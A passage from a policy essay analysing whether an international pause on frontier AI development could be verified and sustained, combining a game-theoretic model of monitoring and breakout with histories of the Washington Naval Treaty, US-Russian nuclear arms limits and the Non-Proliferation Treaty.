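Gan builds these numbers from a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the most powerful AI. The two states expect to share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither state advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. The model subtracts 0.8 for developing AI and 0.2 for pausing. Pausing together is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan acknowledges that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence. The other inputs are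 also illustrative.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. With monitoring, inspectors might catch a breakout in time for the other state to restart its own programme, in which case both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If the chance of getting caught is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. That falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when p is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

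The chance of catching a cheat depends on how hard inspectors look and how long they have. Let m be the average number of findings per month while a breakout is under way, and w the response window in months. The chance of at least one finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383. So deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w.

Monitoring also has to be worth paying for. It costs each state 27m, and each gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from a joint pause instead of a race. Neither will sign if monitoring costs more than that, so

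m ≤ 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556.

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, about five months more than this minimum.

This standard is lenient. The least monitoring that deters cheating at the start would take 31 months on average to find a breakout, and a state that tried one anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government might well want better protection, but raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. Each state would lose about 5.2 from that monitoring, more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

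### How growing compute ends the agreement

The pause freezes AI capabilities, but both countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than the recent global rate of every seven. A secret programme launched later in the pause therefore has more compute and reaches the frozen frontier sooner. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. It falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefits of the pause.

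The result is very sensitive to the price of monitoring.

| Monitoring cost | Response window needed (months) | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 3.45 | month 31.8 |
| Baseline | 6.89 | month 18.9 |
| Double the baseline | 13.79 | never starts |

At half the cost, the limit comes from the length of the pause, which Gan sets at 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. At the baseline cost, an agreement would cover less than a third of Plan A's five-year pause. If the leader took time to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement would end sooner, at month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

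States could make the pause last longer by making it more valuable. If the follower agreed to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors confirmed it, the agreement could last until month 25.5. To address compute growth, Kokotajlo proposes in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal breaks down, both sides should destroy the data centres built since it was made. That would slow an open race after a collapse, but a secret programme could use the new chips until somebody found it.

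The model counts a follower as successful once it passes the leader's frozen frontier. This makes sense if even a temporary lead is useful, perhaps for cyberattacks or military planning. If all that mattered was reaching the most advanced AI first, the follower's breakout would fail, because in Gan's simulation the leader could wait out the full 36-month pause and still finish first, at month 39.6.

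### Closely matched rivals have less time

In the main example, the follower's own research is only as strong as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support. Gan then makes the follower stronger while keeping it six months behind. Research strength in the model rises with the square root of compute, which gives the approximate shares in the first column of the table.

| Follower's research, as a share of the leader's compute | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement can last until |
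|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| 7% | 61% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 18% | 41% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 50% | none | 6.0 | never starts |
| 100% | none | 4.4 | never starts |

All five rows have two states and a six-month lag, but the agreement's length ranges from zero to a year and a half. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it closes the gap, and its research benefits fully from new compute. Deterring a follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, that agreement could start, because 4.4 months is more than the 3.45 needed. It would last about five months by Gan's formula.

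China's real position may be closer to the middle of the table than to the top. Epoch AI estimated in October that China had roughly 14 per cent as much AI compute as the United States. If Chinese labs devoted the same share of their compute to research as American labs and used it equally well, an agreement at the baseline cost would last between two and a half and eight months. This rough inference suggests that the 18.9-month figure is optimistic.

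If the rivals are equal in capability too, any secret progress puts the cheating state ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months' full-speed progress is decisive, then at the baseline cost no agreement can start. If it takes 12 months' worth, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

A bigger lead can make a pause harder to sustain, because the follower must also have something to gain. If the leader expected 55 per cent of the control after an open race instead of 50, the follower would get less from cooperating and find a breakout more tempting. The agreement would then end at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the leader expected 60 per cent. If the follower expected 55 per cent instead, the agreement would last until month 25.7. A wide lead might therefore give the leader more time to respond while giving the follower more reason to cheat.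 Gan varies these two effects separately, so the model can't be used to tell which would matter more.

The leader could also try to slow the follower down. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Better security against theft would therefore help more than these particular limits on hardware, though Gan doesn't estimate how hard any of these changes would be to achieve.

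Plan A would do almost the opposite by making companies publish nearly all their AI research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan should let other companies and countries catch up. In the plan, companies in several countries have reached the frontier by the time of the pause. Open research should make cheating easier to spot, so monitoring would take less effort. But it would also use up the lead that gives states time to respond, and increase the number of states able to build frontier AI just as the pause began.

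### When the threat to race is empty

Deterrence also requires the injured state to carry out its threat. It would do so with the payoffs in the table, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. But those payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, and the chance is 80 per cent in the scenario behind the model. At that level of risk, Gan finds that the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than race too. Racing for half of the control would be worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, less than the extra 0.6 that development would take off the leader's payoff.

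Early in the pause, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout, because a state that cheats has nothing to fear from being caught. This resembles Barrett's finding that states forgive cheats when cooperation is very valuable. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the threat to resume racing becomes credible. By month 10.4, compute growth has made monitoring too expensive. The agreement is therefore enforceable for only about four months, and the two states would have to rely on trust for the first six.

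If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat would be credible from the start, but a pause would be worth so little that the agreement would last only until month 0.1. Halving the monitoring cost would extend the agreement to month 5.3.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In Tan's model, two players are already racing, and a disaster would hurt both equally whoever caused it. A player that waits is no safer from its rival's mistakes, so both race however bad the disaster would be. In Gan's model, states have some reason to hold back, because a second racer raises the risk from 20 to 40 per cent. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation between two players can be stable if the cost of losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of being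 first. In that model, the players choose before the race begins. If that explains the difference, it is a reason to negotiate early even when no further state is about to catch up.

### How states could check on each other

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would require less access, but they would first need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, partly because a cheater could spread one training run over many small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as the size of a detectable facility.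 That figure comes from a single analysis, and the paper does little to investigate how well a state could actively hide such a facility.

Inspectors could check what known chips are doing by having the data centre log its work, then repeating a sample of it on computers that both sides trust. Another method is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, so that they can still run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps, which record the data passing between machines, and its design does not require chips that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective, since a large secret project needs staff.

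Most of these methods were years from ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Astral Codex Ten puts the technology for Plan A one to two years away, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the planners' own assessment lists core work as not started or not on track. Friedman also doubts that any such system can work without trust, because each state would still have to believe the other's initial declaration of its chips and believe that the other's inspectors weren't spies. Fear of spying could be a serious obstacle, and Gan's monitoring cost doesn't include it.

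The equipment looks affordable. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost an extra 0.1 to 1 per cent. None of these works gives a cost per additional state, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Designing the devices and watching the chip factories should cost about the same for two members as for ten. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as usable now but labour-intensive. The labour depends mainly on the number of sites, so 30 data centres in one country need about as many inspectors as 30 spread over six.

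Permission for inspections, however, is harder to get with more states, because each extra government has to open its sites. If every state insisted on sending its own inspectors to every other, ten states would need 90 sets of access rights, compared with two for a pair. A shared inspectorate would need only one set per state. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect verification to be easier if chips are concentrated in fewer countries, since fewer governments would have to take part.

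### What a third state might change

Gan models only two states, but the same calculation gives a rough inference for three. Suppose three equal states expect to share control evenly, and every other number stays the same. A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.2 = 1.9 to each state and an open race 0.6, while a successful breakout still brings 3.2. Each state gains less from the pause than with two, and is more tempted to cheat. The response window would have to be at least 14.4 months, so the agreement could not start with the 12-month window in the main example.

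The threat to retaliate would also be weaker, because racing and waiting would both be worth 0.6. If a three-way race were any more dangerous than a two-way one, waiting would be better. This supports the view that negotiators should agree on a pause while only two states can break it.

That conclusion depends on the third state being a full equal. A state that was far behind would expect little from an open race and so be even more tempted to break out, but it would also take much longer to catch up, which might give the other two enough time to respond. Its main effect on them might then be to raise their monitoring costs. A 10 per cent increase for each would end their agreement at about month 16 instead of month 18.9, and a 75 per cent increase would prevent it from starting.

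### How people behave when they fall behind

In Gan's game, enough monitoring makes a pause possible but does not ensure it. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a government that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Whether the two governments pause then depends largely on how each reacts to the other's actions.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied such reactions in 338 people, who played online in pairs as rival companies. In each round, safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize, but could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of that loss rose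 with their share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, the odds that the player's next choice would be unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

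A pause keeps the follower behind for as long as it lasts, so these results suggest that the follower may be harder to keep in a pause than the leader. They also suggest that one suspected violation could provoke another. But the players were individuals risking their own small winnings, whereas governments would be weighing a danger to everyone. Each race also had only two players, so the experiment cannot show whether a third rival would make people more reckless.

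## Naval and nuclear arms limits when a further power rises

Two efforts by governments to limit their strongest weapons show how a rising power can affect an agreement. In 1922 five naval powers limited their battleships, but the treaty ended after Japan refused to keep accepting a smaller fleet than the United States and Britain. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their nuclear missiles. The last of those limits lapsed in February 2026, while China was rapidly enlarging its arsenal.

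### Five navies and a fixed ratio

Eight great powers had strong fleets in 1914, but war and revolution had cut the number to five by 1921, as the historian Roger Dingman recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The United States, Britain and Japan were still building or planning huge new warships. At a conference in Washington that November, U.S. Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three countries stop, scrap many of their ships and fix the relative sizes of their fleets.

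France and Italy also signed the resulting Washington Naval Treaty, whose text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It set these limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
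| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a capital ship for ten years.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each government told the others when it started and finished a replacement ship and how big the ship was. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that governments could check the rest through spies and newspapers. A battleship was enormous, stood in an open dockyard and took years to finish, so rivals had time to notice an extra one and respond. In Gan's model, the leader has only 12 months to respond at the start of an AI pause.

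Smaller warships had no overall limit, so a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns wider than eight inches. By 1925 the head of the US Navy was asking for cruisers of exactly that size. A cap on training compute might similarly push AI companies to compete harder on algorithms and data.

Governments also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but never agreed on any. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, so outsiders would have had to inspect the factories. Britain opposed inspections partly because they might reveal how far it had run down its military stocks.

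### Why Japan gave up its 60 per cent

Many Japanese admirals wanted a fleet at least 70 per cent as large as America's. The navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, settled for 60 per cent in return for an agreement among the three Pacific powers not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. This meant an American fleet crossing the ocean would have few places to resupply. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the agreement left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

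France and Italy largely dropped out of efforts to extend the limits, leaving the United States, Britain and Japan to negotiate. Their attempt to cap cruisers at Geneva in 1927 failed, partly because the Americans and the British quarrelled over the size and number of ships. The three agreed on limits in London in 1930. The treaty allowed Japan 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved. A gunman shot Hamaguchi six weeks later, and the treaty's opponents gradually pushed its supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

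In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It wanted a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum for all three large navies. Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a newspaper report from that week, quotes the Japanese Foreign Office as saying Japan's lower ratio hurt national prestige and would cause "permanent and profound" discontent. The ministry also argued that advances in ships and aircraft meant the treaty no longer kept Japan safe. Japan asked the other members to join it in giving notice, but none agreed, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*.

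The Americans answered that "Equal armaments do not insure equal security" (Davis, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). The United States and Britain had distant territories to defend, so if all three navies were equal, Japan's would be far stronger than it needed for defence. The Japanese delegates walked out of the final talks in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that March. Davis (1936) admitted in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that neither Japan nor Italy had joined the treaty and that it did not reduce total tonnage.

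The 1922 naval treaty does not seem to have ended because it had too many parties. All five had agreed to it, and the dispute that ended it was between Japan and the two largest naval powers, Britain and the United States. Those three governments failed to reach agreement in 1927, succeeded in 1930 and failed again in 1936, so their number cannot explain the difference. Each additional signatory did make the treaty more fragile, because any member could end it for all five by giving two years' notice.

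The fixed inequality is a better explanation, though Japan had accepted it for more than a decade. By 1934 Japan had grown stronger relative to the other signatories, seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its politicians were afraid to confront the admirals. A signatory could ask for a conference to revise the limits, but any change needed everyone's consent, so the United States and Britain could keep Japan at 60 per cent indefinitely. An AI pause that froze China in second place might provoke a similar objection.

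Dingman also blames the United States and Britain, whose leaders put less effort into the last conference than they had in 1930. Governments had once seen naval limits as a way to save money, but by the mid-1930s they were spending on warships to revive their economies.

### How two superpowers counted missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited weapons they could observe by satellite. They had failed to agree on a freeze in 1964, but by 1972 better satellites let each country count the other's missile silos and submarines without entering its territory. Coe and Vaynman credit this improvement for the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The deal limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile.

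| Treaty | What it limited | Main checks | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites of 100 interceptors and later to one | Satellites | US withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspections | US withdrew in 2019 |
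| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, shared data and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Satellites, shared data and inspections | Expired in February 2026 |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because a state that could shoot down missiles would give its rival a reason to build more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty lasted because it served several purposes at once, with some supporters wanting disarmament, others stability and others an American advantage. The United States eventually left to build defences against smaller states such as North Korea, so a country with very few missiles could weaken an agreement between two major powers.

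The INF Treaty needed inspections because the missiles it banned were small and mobile. American negotiators first proposed inspections of any site at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most secret factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. The Americans also devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

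START I negotiators simplified counting by assuming that every missile of a given type carried a fixed number of warheads. Under New START, inspectors counted the actual number. They chose a missile, the hosts exposed its front end with the warheads covered, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. This was fairly simple with two parties, because both had the same limits and inspection rights, and a single joint commission could settle disputes.

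Britain, France and China already had nuclear weapons when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits in 1972, but their arsenals were too small to upset a balance measured in thousands. When the superpowers agreed on a limit of 6,000 warheads each in 1991, China had a few hundred at most. The agreements depended on how many arsenals were large enough to affect the other parties' calculations, rather than on the total number of nuclear powers.

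### China's missiles and the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty bound the United States and Russia but left China free to build the missiles they had given up. In 2007 the two countries proposed, without success, that others adopt the same ban. China kept building such missiles, and in 2017 the commander of US forces in the Pacific told Congress that the treaty would ban about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force if China joined.

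In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it. President Donald Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced in 2018 that he would leave the treaty. The formal reason was Russia's alleged breach, and NATO allies backed the accusation. China's missiles made leaving more attractive, because the treaty also barred the United States from basing similar missiles on land in Asia. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher capable of firing such missiles to the Philippines.

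Nobody can be sure whether either reason would have been enough alone, but an outsider can damage a treaty without breaking it. Finke expects something similar with AI. International law sometimes lets states leave a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally, and Finke thinks the likely trigger for leaving an AI treaty would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members.

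### How New START ended

During Trump's first term, the United States tried to bring China into talks on replacing New START. American officials put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs at a meeting with Russia in Vienna in June 2020, but China never came. A Chinese official said the country would gladly join if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's size. In 2021 Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed, according to DW.

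Russia stopped taking part in New START's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but not its verification, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?*. Trump did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

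The think tank NIPP (2026) quotes the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, as saying that the United States might soon face two nuclear peers and needed a new kind of treaty. Rubio said China's nuclear stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. The United States wanted a deal that included China as well as Russia, but China replied that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage". According to Larson and Tandon's *US says new nuclear deal should include China* (2026), Russia suggested adding Britain and France, which would bring the number of parties to five.

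### Why three forces cannot all be equal

The same limit can satisfy two rivals, but when there are three, each may want to match the other two combined in case they act together. Let u, r and c be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads. The United States then wants u ≥ r + c, and Russia wants r ≥ u + c. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2c, so both can get what they want only if China has no warheads.

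If China also deployed 1,550 warheads, New START's limit for the United States and Russia, the United States would need 3,100 to match both rivals combined. If Russia then built up to 3,100 to restore equality with the United States, the United States would need 4,650. If all three instead stopped at 1,550, each would face two rivals that together had twice as many warheads as it did.

China is still far below that level. Its 600 warheads include those in storage, and on the same basis the United States has about 3,700. But if China deployed all 600 and Russia deployed 1,550, the United States would need 2,150 deployed warheads to match the two combined, 39 per cent more than Russia. A treaty could avoid some of this by holding China at 600, but that would give China 39 per cent of the American limit, a much worse ratio than Japan had.

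Russia can make the same argument about America's allies. Britain and France have roughly 500 warheads between them, not far short of China's total. If the United States demands extra warheads because of China and Russia demands extra because of Britain and France, neither can be satisfied. Counting by blocs would give a more balanced result. With Russia and the United States at 1,550 each, the American side would have about 2,050 warheads and the Russian and Chinese side about 2,150. But Russia and China would have to accept being counted as one side, and further growth in China's arsenal would upset the balance.

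All of this depends on two rivals being likely to act together. The naval powers faced the same worry in 1921, when Britain and Japan were allies. Their combined limit of 840,000 tons would have been 60 per cent above America's. Britain and Japan gave up the alliance as part of the Washington settlement, which made it easier for the United States to compare itself with each separately.

The parity problem is much worse for a state that plans to destroy its rivals' weapons before they can use them than for one that only needs to be able to retaliate. Suppose a state that only needs to retaliate thinks 200 surviving warheads would deter each rival, so it needs 400 to survive if it has two rivals. If half its warheads are on submarines that nobody can find, a force of 800 is enough, and all three states can have 800. A state that plans to strike first needs more warheads whenever either rival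 builds more.

In an AI pause, the equivalent dispute would probably be over chips. Two states under the same training cap could run more copies of a model by joining forces, though that alone would not give them a more capable one. A third government that expected them to cooperate might therefore demand a larger share of the world's compute.

### What has followed

After New START expired, the Kremlin said that Russian and American negotiators had agreed on the need for new talks soon (Keaten, 2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found that there was no dialogue on the subject. According to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026), Trump said in October that talks with both Russia and China were under way and that China might match the American arsenal within five years. Matching it that soon would take a much faster build-up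 than Rubio's figures imply. At their rate of about 70 extra warheads a year, China would need more than 13 years to reach even 1,550.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first summit of its kind. Their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limits and gave no date for talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

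One possible sign of movement was that Xi Jinping's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said that morning that China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its own build-up, so China may not have dropped the condition. The association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there were no negotiations in any format as of December, and that regular nuclear talks between the three countries, Britain and France since 2010 have produced no tangible results.

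A treaty need not give the three countries equal arsenals. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi propose five practical measures that address each country's worries, and the countries could adopt them separately or together. For AI, states that could not agree on shares of compute might still agree to report accidents or large training runs.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation for the rarity of arms control that does not depend on the number of states. They argue that a government could ease fears of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but a visit to check for banned weapons may also show how to attack the base or reveal how weak the army is.

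In their model, one state might arm in secret and another tries to detect it. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or to gain an advantage in an arms race.

For example, suppose a secret attempt to arm lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and success is worth 50 more than being caught. The attempt is then worth 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Suppose a state also loses benefits from the deal worth 10 if it is caught or if its success reveals the cheating. If monitoring detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability q, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9q). If future payoffs are not discounted, this loss deters cheating when q is at least one third. The states can agree without inspections if satellites and spies achieve that detection rate on their own; otherwise,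 inspectors must make up the difference. A deal is then possible if a state can allow a detection rate of 50 per cent without exposing too many secrets, but not if the most it can safely allow is 20 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the inspections could have helped it do so. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also apply their argument to the interwar powers and the Cold War. The three cases together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

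Coe and Vaynman's argument gives some reason for hope about AI, because they expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian sites in open societies than at military sites in secretive ones, and most large data centres belong to companies. The sensor at the missile factory is also a precedent for devices that could check a data centre without copying its models. However, China's government is more secretive, and a data centre that served the military would be harder to open to inspectors in any country.

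More parties could make the exposure from inspections worse, because each inspecting government might pass on what it learned. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that would report only whether a state was complying, but every member would have to trust it. Ten states would probably find it harder to agree on a monitor than two would.

### Weighing the explanations

Japan left the naval treaty even though the treaty had no inspections that could expose its secrets, so the danger of inspections cannot explain every failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because inspections reveal so much, but Japanese politics wrecked this treaty without them. Their theory is better at explaining which weapons states agree to limit than why states later abandon those limits.

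Technology also determines what states can limit. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states want to curb the military uses without losing the civilian ones. AI models resemble the aircraft that interwar governments failed to limit, because the same model can write software for a bank or carry out a cyberattack. The data centres that train these models are more like battleships, because they are large and hard to hide. A pause that limited large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than one that tried to separate civilian from military AI.

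Low trust helped to end New START, though it had not prevented agreement during the Cold War. The treaty had only two members, and Russia stopped cooperating with inspections after invading Ukraine. The American government also had complaints unrelated to China. A senior official called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage", according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification becomes useful only once both sides are open to a deal.

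China's rise does more to explain why nothing has replaced New START. The United States could have accepted Putin's offer while it negotiated, but it wanted a treaty that included China, and China refused. This supports the case for agreeing on an AI pause before a third state catches up, but only if the agreement can survive that state's arrival. The two-party nuclear treaties had no rule for when an outsider's arsenal became large enough to matter. The naval powers included the rising state from the start, but it could get a larger share only if the states it was catching up with consented.

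## Keeping the number of nuclear-armed states small

The United States and the Soviet Union could bargain over missiles between themselves because no other country had enough to matter. In the early 1960s many people expected that to change. Only four countries had nuclear weapons when President Kennedy (1963) warned in *The President's News Conference* that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

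*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built a few bombs and then dismantled them. For more than half a century, governments have tried to hold the number down with a treaty, inspections and export controls, which together make up the non-proliferation regime.

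### Who could build a bomb, and who did

Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one, so the figures were more of a warning than a forecast. Three months later, American intelligence agencies gave a more careful estimate in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), which named eight more countries that could build and deliver nuclear weapons within a decade.

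| Country | Estimated time from decision to first test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Never built weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Built weapons but has never confirmed it |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Never built weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Never built weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 years | Never built weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Never built weapons |
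| China | Already under way | Tested a device in 1964 |

Only three of the eight built weapons. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea were not on the list, and built theirs after the decade was over. The agencies thought a minimal programme would cost just $140 million to $180 million up to the first test, and that political and military motives would matter more than wealth or skill. They seem to have been right about motives, since Canada was the closest to a bomb and never built one.

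A count of frontier-capable states could be misleading in the same way, because it might include governments that would gladly stop and omit a poorer one determined to catch up.

### The bargain in the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967. These five promise to pursue disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology.

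The superpowers could agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War because neither wanted more nuclear states, even among its own allies. In *Memorandum from Conger to Brubeck, September 27*, Conger (1962) forwarded a letter expressing high confidence that the Soviet Union would keep a promise not to transfer weapons, since keeping it was in the Soviet interest.

France and China didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The CIA had expected China to refuse such an agreement and had doubted that France or Israel would sign. It still thought the agreement would inhibit other countries that stayed out and strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb. So the treaty worked for two decades without two of the five recognised nuclear powers, but its main purpose was to prevent new ones.

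The recognised powers have not kept their side of the bargain very well. The US State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* warned in the 1960s that other countries would probably not abstain indefinitely if the superpowers kept up their arms race. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

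In May 2026 the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed document for the third time running. The last-minute obstacle was a dispute over a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The treaty still legally binds its members.

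### How sellers closed the market

India made its 1974 device with plutonium from the CIRUS research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful use, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) attributes such sales to competition, in which a supplier that insisted on strict conditions could lose the customer to one that didn't.

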